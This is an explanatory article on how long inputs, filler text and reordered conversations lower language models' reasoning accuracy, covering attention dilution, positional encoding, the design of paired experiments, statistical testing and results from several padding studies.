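# How long inputs and disrupted conversations lower language models' reasoning accuracy: measurement and causes

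## How a language model reads a long input or a conversation

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing which piece of text is likely to come next, given everything written so far. Companies sell such models as assistants that answer questions about contracts, program code or meeting records, and that work through problems with users over long chats. A model that solves a problem in a short, tidy form often fails when the same problem is part of a long input, is presented in a different order, or is split across many messages.

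Suppose a bakery bakes 40 rolls in the morning. By noon it has sold 28, and it then bakes 10 more. How many rolls does it have? The answer is 22. In the short form of this problem, the model receives only those sentences. In the buried form, the same sentences are scattered through fifty pages of council minutes, with the question at the end. In the conversational form, a user sends them one message at a time and in the wrong order, starting with the 10 extra rolls, and the model replies after each message. All three forms contain the same necessary information, but a model's accuracy can differ between them.

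Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured one such difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion learned parameters, answered 59.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. With the questions intact but the input padded to 4,096 tokens (a token is often a word or part of a word), its accuracy was 57.5% when the padding was neutral text and 36.0% when it was blank space. The model is far smaller than the ones companies now sell, so the size of its drop does not reliably predict theirs.

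The *evidence* is the part of the input needed to answer the question, here the sentences about the rolls. The council minutes are *filler*, which is added text that is not needed for the answer and neither resembles nor contradicts the evidence. If the minutes also mentioned another bakery with 60 rolls, that sentence would be a *distractor*, added text that does resemble or contradict the evidence.

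### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes. This method builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new symbol. It stops when the vocabulary reaches its intended size, typically between 32,000 and 128,000 entries. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. For example, "cryptocurrency" might become "crypt", "ocur" and "rency".

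Each model family has its own tokenizer, so the same text can take up different numbers of tokens in different models. The four-digit numbers in Liu's tests take up five tokens in the Qwen and SmolLM2 models but three in OLMo and Llama. A length in tokens therefore means little unless the experimenter also names the tokenizer.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, counting both input and output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Anthropic's *Context windows* page lists a million tokens for recent Claude models and 200,000 for the rest. The count includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer, which Anthropic calls thinking. These limits don't measure how accurately a model uses a text that fills the window.

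### How a chat becomes one sequence

A language model receives a chat as one unbroken sequence of tokens. Software called the chat template joins the messages and puts special tokens around each to mark its role. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three traditional roles: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the model's replies. A *turn* is one message by the user or the assistant. At the end of the sequence, the template places the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there until it produces the token that closes the turn.

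Developers mark roles in different ways. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose format uses one separator token where OpenAI's older ChatML format uses two. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records the markers for every open model in its experiments and runs each model with its own template, so that the format matches the one from training. This matters when testing conversations because a transcript pasted into a single user message is a different input from the same transcript with its role markers.

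The model's input also grows with every turn. According to Anthropic's page, the input for each turn contains all of the earlier conversation, including the model's replies, plus the new message. If every user message has 50 tokens and every reply has 300, the input at the tenth user message has 3,200 tokens, 2,700 of them from the model's own replies. A mistake in the second reply is still part of that input, in the same sequence as the user's facts.

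How much of a conversation stays in the input can vary with the model and the application. By default, Anthropic's software keeps the thinking from earlier turns for its newer models and removes it for many older ones, so two models can receive different inputs from the same visible conversation. Some chat applications also drop or summarise the oldest messages as the context window fills.

### Attention and the weight on the evidence

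*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1). It then updates these vectors repeatedly. The step in which one token's vector takes in information from other tokens is called attention.

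For every token, the model computes three further vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model compares its query with the keys of the tokens available to it. For each key, it takes the dot product with the query, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. It then divides the sum by a constant that keeps the results in a workable range. The resulting score is higher the better the query and key match. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to compute a weighted average of the values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets this as a memory searched by content, in which the weights show which addresses match a request and the output blends their contents.

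For a token that holds the evidence, Liu writes the weight as

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $a^*$ is the attention weight on the evidence, a share between 0 and 1; $s^*$ is the evidence's score; and $s_j$ is the score of token $j$. The sum runs over all tokens other than the evidence. Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score makes every term positive and turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so a token whose score is higher by 1 gets about 2.718 times the weight.

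In an invented example, the evidence has a score of 10 and 1,000 filler tokens each have a score of 0. The formula gives the evidence 96% of the weight. With 32,000 filler tokens, the evidence receives 41%. Adding one distractor token with a score of 10 to the original 1,000 fillers reduces the evidence's share to 49%. This fall in the weight on the evidence as other tokens take larger shares is called attention dilution. Under this formula, it can come from many weak competitors or a few strong ones.

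A real model has no single $a^*$, because it computes attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads in each layer of their main model, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32. Evidence also usually spans several tokens. Liu picks the eight heads that put the most weight on the evidence when no other text surrounds it, adds up their weights over the evidence tokens, and averages over the heads, always measuring from the last token of the question. Choosing different heads could change the result. A high weight also doesn't show what the model does with the evidence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves.

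### The causal mask, layers and residual connections

A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The transformer enforces this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the scores are converted into weights. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, later tokens get no weight. The rule suits a model that generates text from left to right, because later tokens do not exist yet when it generates each one.

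The mask makes the order of an input matter. When a question comes after a document, the model can use the whole document to process the question, but it has computed the document's vectors without the question. Putting the question first lets the model use it when computing the vectors for all the text that follows.

A transformer applies attention in a sequence of layers. The original transformer had 6 layers in the part that writes the output; the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32, and the largest Llama 3.1 has 126. Each layer consists of an attention step and a small network that processes every token's vector separately. Both steps have a residual connection, which means the model adds the step's result to the vector that went in instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and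 the outputs of all earlier layers, and information written into it stays until a later layer removes it.

Stacked layers let the model use the result of one lookup in another. In the bakery problem, an early layer could copy information about the bakery into the vector for "it" in "it has sold 28". A later layer could then copy information about the sale, already tied to the bakery, to the end of the question. Each step in such a sequence must carry information from an earlier token to a later one.

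### Positional encoding

Attention compares tokens by their content and, by itself, captures almost nothing about their order. The causal mask provides some implicit information about order, since the first token can attend only to itself and the hundredth can attend to a hundred tokens. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes that the order is otherwise lost. Models therefore need a positional encoding, which adds information about each token's position to the computation. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's starting vector.

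*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding, or RoPE, the most common method today for encoding token positions. RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, only the difference between their rotations affects the score, so the score depends on the contents of the two vectors and the distance $m - n$. For example, the same query and key three tokens apart get the same score at the start of a document as at its end.

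The pairs rotate at different speeds. The fastest turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, which distinguishes tokens that are close together. With 128 numbers per head and the base of 10,000 in Roitman's formula, the slowest pair needs roughly 54,000 tokens for a full turn, so it changes noticeably only over long distances. According to Su and colleagues, RoPE makes the dependency between two tokens decay as the distance between them grows. *RoVE* (2026) adds that RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so distance affects how much a token contributes but not the content it passes on.

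Putting ten thousand tokens of filler between the evidence and the question divides attention weight among ten thousand more tokens, and it also moves the evidence ten thousand positions further from the question. Either change could lower accuracy, so an experiment that only adds filler can't separate their effects.

### Retrieval, reasoning and what an experimenter can change

*Retrieval* means finding the evidence in the input and reproducing it. *Reasoning* means deriving something from the evidence that the input does not state. Liu's main task requires only retrieval, because the context includes a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the code. The bakery problem requires both, since the model has to find 40, 28 and 10 and then do the sum. If the model misses the last baking and answers 12, it has calculated correctly from incomplete evidence,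 whereas if it quotes all three numbers and answers 32, the error is in its reasoning. A test that only marks answers right or wrong does not distinguish between these errors.

Experiments on these failures change one or more of four properties of the input.

| Property | What it would mean in the bakery problem |
|---|---|
| Length | Five pages of council minutes around the evidence, or fifty |
| Content of the added text | Minutes, blank space, or the sales figures of other bakeries, all at one length |
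| Position of the evidence | The rolls at the start, in the middle or at the end of the minutes |
| Order | The same sentences or messages in a different sequence |

In ordinary documents these properties change together. A longer report usually contains more passages that resemble the evidence, and adding text after the evidence moves the evidence toward the front. Experiments need to control position separately because of the "lost in the middle" pattern, in which models are less accurate when the evidence is in the middle of the input than when it is at either end. Liu's main comparison keeps the length and the evidence's position fixed and varies only the surrounding text.

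Order is harder to isolate, because only some texts still make sense when rearranged. The sentences "The bakery on Hill Street has 40 rolls. The bakery on Mill Lane has 25." can be swapped without changing their meaning. But swapping "A bakery baked 40 rolls. By noon it had sold 28." gives "By noon it had sold 28. A bakery baked 40 rolls." Nothing before "it" now names a seller, and the reader cannot yet know what 28 counts. The swap damages *discourse flow*, the order and links that let a reader understand each sentence or turn from those before it. Conversations also have discourse flow, so a message such as "and then 10 more" makes sense only after the right earlier message.

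In the swapped version, the causal mask prevents the vector for "it" from including anything about the bakery, because the bakery comes later. The tokens of the second sentence, and of any question that follows, can still draw on both sentences, so the information remains available. But the model has to link "it" to the bakery while processing those later tokens, whereas in the original order it could already have done so when processing "it".

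## Designing a comparison that isolates length or order

To test whether length or order lowers a model's accuracy, an experimenter needs two versions of each problem that differ only in that property. The experimenter first chooses problems that the model solves in short form, then builds the pairs, sets the scoring rules, collects several answers to each version, and analyses the results pair by pair.

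### Choosing problems and building pairs

A problem that the model fails in short form can't show a drop in accuracy, so the experimenter screens the problems first, for example by asking the model each one four times and keeping those it answers correctly at least three times. Some problems pass this screen by luck, and the model will do worse on them the next time, whatever the length of the input. The experimenter therefore discards the screening answers and collects new ones for both versions.

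In a length pair, the question, instructions and evidence stay the same and only the surrounding text grows, as in padding experiments. An order pair contains the same sentences in two arrangements, so its length barely changes. The experimenter has to check that rearranging the text doesn't change the correct answer, and should try several arrangements. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, put the same five worked examples before 1,000 multiple-choice questions and varied only the order of the examples. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% over five orders. A comparison of only two of these orders could have shown a difference as small as 0.9 points or as large as 34.

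The same questions also have to appear at every length. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, wrote new questions for each length of a fictional encyclopedia, and Gemini Flash seemed to improve from 90% to 100% on one format as the text grew from a nominal 256,000 tokens to 512,000. It showed no such gain on a fixed set of 20 questions asked at every length, so the improvement came from easier questions. One weakness of the fixed set is that its evidence is always near the start of the longer texts, because Eliav took the questions from the shortest text, which opens all the others.

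A test can also vary position by accident. In one of Verma's tests, the model had to find several strings hidden in a long text. It found all of them in 25% of trials with four strings and in 85% with eight, although more strings should make the task harder. The program that placed the strings had put more of them near the end when there were eight. Verma discarded the result and fixed the positions.

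### When longer inputs bring harder problems

Looking up one bakery's sales in a list uses only one line, however long the list is. Adding up all the bakeries' sales uses every line. Finding every pair with equal sales requires comparing pairs of bakeries, and the number of pairs roughly quadruples when the list doubles in length. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) classifies long-input tasks by whether the work stays constant, grows linearly or grows quadratically with input length. When the task is to add up sales, a lower score on a longer list may come from the extra arithmetic rather than the length itself.

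Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) met this problem in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* and redesigned their test to deal with it. Prolog is a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out whether a claim follows from them. In one example, Alice may open a staff portal if she has approval and training. Approval requires verification, verification requires a background check, and a background check requires a confirmed identity. Proving that Alice has access takes a chain of four rules, so the proof has depth 4. The models had to judge whether a claim was provable. Half the claims were, so guessing would score 50%.

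Every rule and fact in these programs was necessary for the proof, so deeper proofs came with longer programs. The median program had 133 tokens at depth 0 and about 62,000 at depth 22, and length and depth correlated at 0.97. Separating their effects requires long programs with shallow proofs or short programs with deep ones, and the data contained almost none. A logistic regression, which estimates how each property relates to the odds of a right answer while holding the other constant, gave a coefficient of -1.48 for length and -0.15 for depth in four open models, and the depth coefficient was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). But with so few programs of the kind needed, random variation can determine how a regression divides the loss in accuracy between length and depth, so these coefficients don't establish that length caused nearly all of it.

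For the rerun, Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs and asked about claims at six depths in each, so shallow and deep proofs used the same text. The correlation between length and depth fell to 0.0003. The coefficients for length (-0.54) and depth (-0.36) were now both significant.

| Proof depth | Median tokens, original test | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, shared programs (median 2,604 tokens) |
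|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Accuracy falls by 17 points down the last column, where depth grows and length stays the same. It falls by almost 14 points across the top row, where the program grows from 133 tokens to 2,604 and depth stays at 0. At depth 10, the two tests have nearly the same length and accuracy, which suggests that little else changed between them.

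Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a right answer when length or depth increases by one standard deviation. A coefficient of -0.54 multiplies the odds by 0.58, which would lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 70%, while -0.36 would lower it from 80% to 74%. Program lengths vary far less in the rerun than in the original test, so one standard deviation is a smaller change in length in the rerun, and -0.54 is not directly comparable with -1.48.

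The rerun separates length from depth but not from distractors, because the extra text consists of rules and facts in the same form as the evidence. A stricter test of length would present a claim with only the rules it needs, then the same claim and rules surrounded by unrelated prose.

With existing documents, experimenters often have to rely on statistical adjustment. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) studied 6,550 questions from 17 sources, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, they measured how much of the text the evidence fills, how widely it is scattered and how many dependent steps lead to the answer. With these properties held constant, an increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length within a task was associated with a 1.66-point drop in score. The corresponding drops were 2.14 points for the amount of evidence, 1.60 for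 the number of steps and 1.10 for scatter. Qin and colleagues stress that these are associations. The adjustment also depends on how accurate the measurements are, and the two models that mapped the reasoning steps agreed on the number of steps for 65.6% of the questions.

### Fixing the scoring and sampling repeatedly

The experimenter chooses the rule for scoring replies before looking at any results. Verma scored one set of replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems with three plausible rules for finding the final answer, and got accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The lowest-scoring rule sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. A poor rule distorts a comparison most when the model phrases its replies differently in the two versions, so the experimenter should check replies from both by hand. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes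 such a check for answers that a second model extracted from conversations. Human annotators found the extraction 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task, and the researchers corrected statistically for the remaining error.

A model can answer the same input differently each time, because it usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only prediction noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which question difficulty is evenly spread. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds without more questions. Four answers to each of 100 problems are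 not 400 independent results, so the experimenter first averages the scores within each problem. Some conversation experiments also report separate scores for aptitude, which measures a model's best results, and unreliability, which measures how widely its results vary.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. It is also useful to compare two batches of answers collected under identical conditions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. A clear difference between two batches of short-version answers would point to a fault in the procedure.

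### Analysing the pairs

In an invented example, a model answers 100 problems once in short form and once in long form.

| | Right when long | Wrong when long |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when short** | 60 | 18 |
| **Wrong when short** | 6 | 16 |

Accuracy falls from 78% to 66%. On 76 problems the two versions have the same outcome, so the evidence for a difference lies in the other 24, called discordant pairs. The exact McNemar test, a version of a method that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only these. If length made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is

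$$p = 2 \times \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{24}{k}}{2^{24}} = 2 \times \frac{190{,}051}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.023$$

Here $\binom{24}{k}$ is the number of ways $k$ of the 24 pairs can favour the long version. A standard unpaired test, which treats 78 and 66 as scores on unrelated sets of problems, gives a p of about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Miller's formula for paired differences gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 21 points, so the loss is probably real but its size is quite uncertain.

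Two accuracy figures alone are not enough to run this test. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two cases in which one program scores 99.7% and another 99.6% on 10,000 items. The discordant pairs split 11 to 1 in one case (p ≈ 0.006) and 25 to 15 in the other (p ≈ 0.15).

McNemar's test uses one result for each version of a question. When the model answers each question several times, the experimenter can compare the average scores with a paired bootstrap, which *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) describes. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the questions, keeping all versions of each question together, and recalculates the difference. For a test with six lengths, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a suitable method, although the paper is about comparing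 several models. The method fits all the scores at once, allows for the difficulty of each question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test with one answer per problem to detect the difference. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

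### Points and relative drops

The loss in the invented example is 12 percentage points, or about 15% of the original accuracy (12 divided by 78). Another model that fell from 40% to 28% would also lose 12 points, but 30% of its accuracy. A third that fell from 40% to 34% would lose only 6 points, but 15% of its accuracy, about the same share as the first. A table that mixes the two measures can therefore rank the models wrongly.

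*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell from 72.23% to 53.48% under a tight output limit, a drop of 18.75 percentage points, or about 26% in relative terms. If only the 26% were given, this drop would look bigger than a 20-point loss from another experiment, although it is smaller in points.

Relative drops are also harder to interpret when a model can guess correctly. On a yes-or-no test, a fall from 100% to 75% is a 25% relative drop, but the model has lost half of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. In the invented example, the model solved 78 problems in short form and failed 18 of them (23%) in long form. That 23% differs from the relative drop in accuracy because it leaves out the six problems the model solved only in long form.

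### Errors that mimic degradation

Software may truncate the input before the model receives it. Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer, defaults to a context of about 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of video memory, according to its *Context length* page. When a conversation exceeds the limit, Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error or visible warning, as FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* explains. OpenAI's interface rejects an oversized input by default, but has a setting that drops items from the start of the conversation instead. This kind of truncation appears in the results as a sudden drop in accuracy at one length, worst for evidence near the beginning. The number of tokens the model processed should also stop rising as the input grows.

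**Exhausted output budgets.** When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 output tokens on the school mathematics problems, 59.2% of replies hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, 0.2% hit it and accuracy was 93.18%. On a subset of 512 problems, raising the limit corrected 197 answers and made no correct answers wrong, a more one-sided split than the 18 to 6 above. Long inputs can also cut replies short, since 30,000 tokens of input in a 32,000-token window leave 2,000 for the reply.

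Truncation shows up as a growing share of replies whose recorded stop reason is the length limit. The data originally released with *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lacked stop reasons, so readers couldn't use them to tell how many replies the limit had cut off. In the Prolog test, the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of output tokens even at depth 10. Two of these models were among the four in the rerun, so unfinished answers may account for part of the rerun's depth effect.

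Comparing finished with unfinished replies is a poor way to estimate how much a token limit lowers accuracy. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports 99.0% accuracy for finished replies and 31.8% for those cut off at 512 tokens, but the problems that need longer replies are probably also harder. A safer way to estimate the effect is to rerun the problems that had unfinished replies with a larger limit.

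**Unparseable answers** are replies from which the scoring program extracts nothing. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that pattern-matching failed on 8.1% of a small Llama 3 model's replies to one science test and on 47.4% of its replies to MMLU-Pro. If the share of unparseable replies rises with input length, the model may still be reaching the right answer but not giving it in the expected format. Reading a sample of the replies can show whether this is happening.

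**Refusals and default answers.** Eliav asked models to confirm false statements about the fictional encyclopedia. Claude Haiku never declined to answer at 2,000 tokens but declined in 89.6% of cases at 128,000. A refusal is still a failure to answer, but counting it as a wrong answer hides the fact that the model declined. A default answer is harder to notice. In the Prolog test, several models increasingly answered "unprovable" as the problems grew, which keeps accuracy near 50% when half the claims are unprovable. Scoring provable and unprovable claims separately reveals this default, because accuracy falls much faster on the provable ones.

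**Memorised test items.** A model that saw a problem in training may recall the answer to the short version but fail when the wording or surrounding text changes. This failure looks like a loss of reasoning. Memorised facts can also hide a real loss, since the model can answer without finding the evidence in the text. Qin and colleagues removed questions that a screening model answered correctly without the text, and Eliav's encyclopedia contains only invented names. For older problems, the experimenter can change the names and numbers and retest the short version. If accuracy falls, part of the original short score probably came from memory.

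## Adding filler to a fixed problem: does length alone lower accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy falls in padding experiments because of the number of tokens itself or because of what the added tokens contain. Their results are hard to compare because the experiments differ in the filler used, its position and the kind of answer required.

### True/false questions padded to 3,000 tokens

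Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, built 300 true/false questions that each require two facts to answer. In one, Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the model has to judge whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. Other questions say which room a person is in and describe that room, or give two facts about a person and a rule that combines them. The names are random, so the model can't answer from memory.

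Levy and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand each fact into a paragraph of about 125 tokens without adding information, and they checked the results by hand. Each problem had two of these paragraphs, or about 250 tokens before padding. They then padded it to roughly 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens with one of three kinds of text: more copies of the same two paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions of the same type, or a continuous passage from a book. They placed the two key paragraphs together at the start, middle or end of the text, or apart at random positions.

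Average accuracy across five models of the time, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% to 68% when padding lengthened the input to 3,000 tokens. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Accuracy dropped noticeably beyond 500 tokens even when the key paragraphs were next to each other, and it dropped further when padding separated them.

For most models, filler from books lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from similar questions did. Levy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because unrelated text should be easier to ignore. One possible reason for the result is that a paragraph about someone's marble floor interrupts a continuous story but fits easily among other paragraphs about rooms.

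Padding the input with copies comes closest to testing length alone, because it adds no new content and both facts appear throughout the input. Accuracy still fell as the number of copies grew, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than they did with irrelevant text. However, a 3,000-token input repeats each paragraph about a dozen times, which few real documents do, so the repetition itself may have caused some of the loss.

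As inputs grew, some models also more often answered "false" or replied that the text contained too little information, a reply Levy and colleagues counted as wrong. Part of the 24-point loss therefore consists of refusals and default answers. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, models more often gave the answer before the steps as inputs grew, and their steps more often omitted one of the two facts. The odds of a wrong answer were about 3.6 times as high when the answer came first, and 3.1 times as high when a fact was missing. Step-by-step reasoning raised most models' accuracy by a similar amount at every length, so their accuracy still fell with length. Only GPT-4 benefited more from it as inputs grew.

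Next-word prediction, a common way to test models on long inputs, would not have revealed these failures. As the texts grew, the models predicted the next word more accurately but answered the questions less accurately, and the correlation between the two measures was -0.95.

### Checking that the model can still copy the evidence

A model that gives a wrong answer on a 3,000-token input may have overlooked one of the facts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by testing whether models could still recite the evidence word for word.

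Each of their inputs began with the evidence in one piece, continued with filler, and ended with the question. They put the evidence at the start because models usually find text there easily. The experiments covered four tasks:

| Task | Evidence, before the filler | Question, after the filler |
|---|---|---|
| VarSum | The values of 50 variables | The sum of three of them |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | A word problem with worked reasoning steps | What the problem asks for |
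| MMLU | The text of a multiple-choice question | The four options |
| HumanEval | The description of a program function | The instruction to write it |

In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to repeat the evidence and the question exactly, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays by the programmer Paul Graham as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler. But its accuracy on these problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, a drop of 24.2 percentage points (which Du and colleagues write as 24.2%).

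Filler reduced recitation more in some other cases. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, recited 97.4% of the MMLU problems without filler and 68.5% with 30,000 tokens of essays. But at shorter lengths, accuracy fell much more than recitation. With 7,500 tokens of essays, Llama still recited 92% of the VarSum problems, while its accuracy on the sums dropped from 96% to 37%. Mistral still recited 98%, and its accuracy dropped from 68% to 24%.

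In one of the paper's examples, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and the model must find x3, which is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model works out that x2 is 100, but then concludes that it cannot determine x3 because it does not have the value of x2.

Exact recitation shows that a model can retrieve the evidence when it tries to copy it, but not that it used all of the evidence to solve the problem, which it did in a separate run with different instructions. This difference between copying and solving matters most on MMLU, where the prompt asked only for the number of the correct option. A model copying a text can use each word it has written to find the next, but a model that has to name an option immediately must draw on the whole question text in a single step.

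### Spaces, masked filler and evidence beside the question

Even irrelevant essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with spaces as filler. In another version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but its positions still counted. This put the question 30,000 positions after the evidence, with nothing visible to the model in between. In a third version, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was directly beside the question.

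The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B without filler and the change, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each kind.

| | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without filler | 96–97% | 86–88% | 63% | 57% |
| Essays between evidence and question | -85.0 | -12.3 | -24.2 | -47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | -48.0 | -7.0 | -20.2 | -31.7 |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | -50.0 | -19.6 | -21.1 | -50.0 |
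| Spaces before both | -20.0 | -7.1 | -19.4 | -18.3 |

The loss on MMLU barely depends on what the filler is or where it is placed. More than half of it appears with only 3,750 spaces, which lower Llama's accuracy by 11.5 points. The loss on VarSum depends heavily on both. Replacing essays with spaces almost halves it, and moving the spaces in front of the evidence more than halves it again. Most of the 85-point loss therefore came from the content of the essays and the separation of the evidence from the question.

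The bottom row best supports the paper's title. The evidence and the question are as close together as in the short version, and the filler adds no distracting words, but Llama still loses 7 to 20 points and Mistral loses 8 to 17. The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain because the scores change irregularly with length and Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. However, the losses appear in both models and all four tasks. They could still be specific to spaces, because a long run of blank space is an unusual input.

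Masking may do more than remove distraction. If that were its only effect, it should never lower accuracy more than visible essays of the same length. But on GSM8K, Llama lost 19.6 points with masking and 12.3 with the essays. Mistral showed the expected order on the same task, losing 15.1 points with masking and 34.2 with the essays.

**Closed models gave uneven results.** Du and colleagues also put spaces between the evidence and the question for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.0. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while both GPT-4o and Gemini still solved every VarSum problem. Gemini improved on GSM8K, from 83.2% without filler to 91.8% with 15,000 spaces and 89.4% with 30,000. These figures come from the paper's table; its prose places the larger gain at 30,000 spaces. Blank space adds nothing useful to a mathematics problem, so a gain this large suggests that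 something else changed along with length, perhaps the format of Gemini's replies.

The Claude model is listed as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text but as Claude 3.5 in the table. In the table, its four VarSum scores are identical to its four HumanEval scores. They match whole numbers of correct answers out of 164, the size of HumanEval, whereas every other VarSum score is a whole percentage. The scores almost certainly belong to HumanEval, which leaves Claude without a VarSum result. On MMLU, Claude's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6% at 30,000 spaces. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its replies probably named no option, and the 67.6-point drop is not a good measure of lost reasoning.

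### Reciting the evidence, then solving

If a model can copy evidence from far away in a long input but can't use it from there, it might do better by copying it first. Du and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. The model first writes out the relevant passages from the long input. It then gets a new prompt containing only those passages and the question.

For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, with essays as filler, the results were:

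| Filler tokens | Direct answer | Recite, then solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

The remedy raises accuracy by 31.2 points at 26,250 tokens. It also raises accuracy by 5.6 points with no filler, when there is nothing to shorten, so some of the benefit comes from reciting the problem rather than from a shorter input. The shorter prompt also moves the evidence next to the question, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of fewer tokens from the effect of placing the evidence closer to the question.

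GPT-4o gained much less. Du and colleagues tested it on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a set of synthetic long-input tests. In both tasks, the model must find the answer among many documents. The largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens on the harder task. On the easier task at 128,000 tokens, accuracy stayed at 88.2%.

The method also fails when recitation fails, because any fact the model leaves out of the copy is also missing from the second prompt. The researchers did not report RULER results for the open models, because poor retrieval made the method score lower than the direct approach.

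### Visible filler as a control for masked filler

Liu argues that masking the filler introduces a problem other than length, even though the model can attend only to the evidence and the question. He produced the same effect by deleting the filler and raising the position numbers of the text after it. A masked input is therefore equivalent to the short problem with a gap in its position numbers. With rotary position embedding, this gap makes the question's queries and the evidence's keys differ by a rotation that, in training, occurred only when thousands of tokens stood between them.

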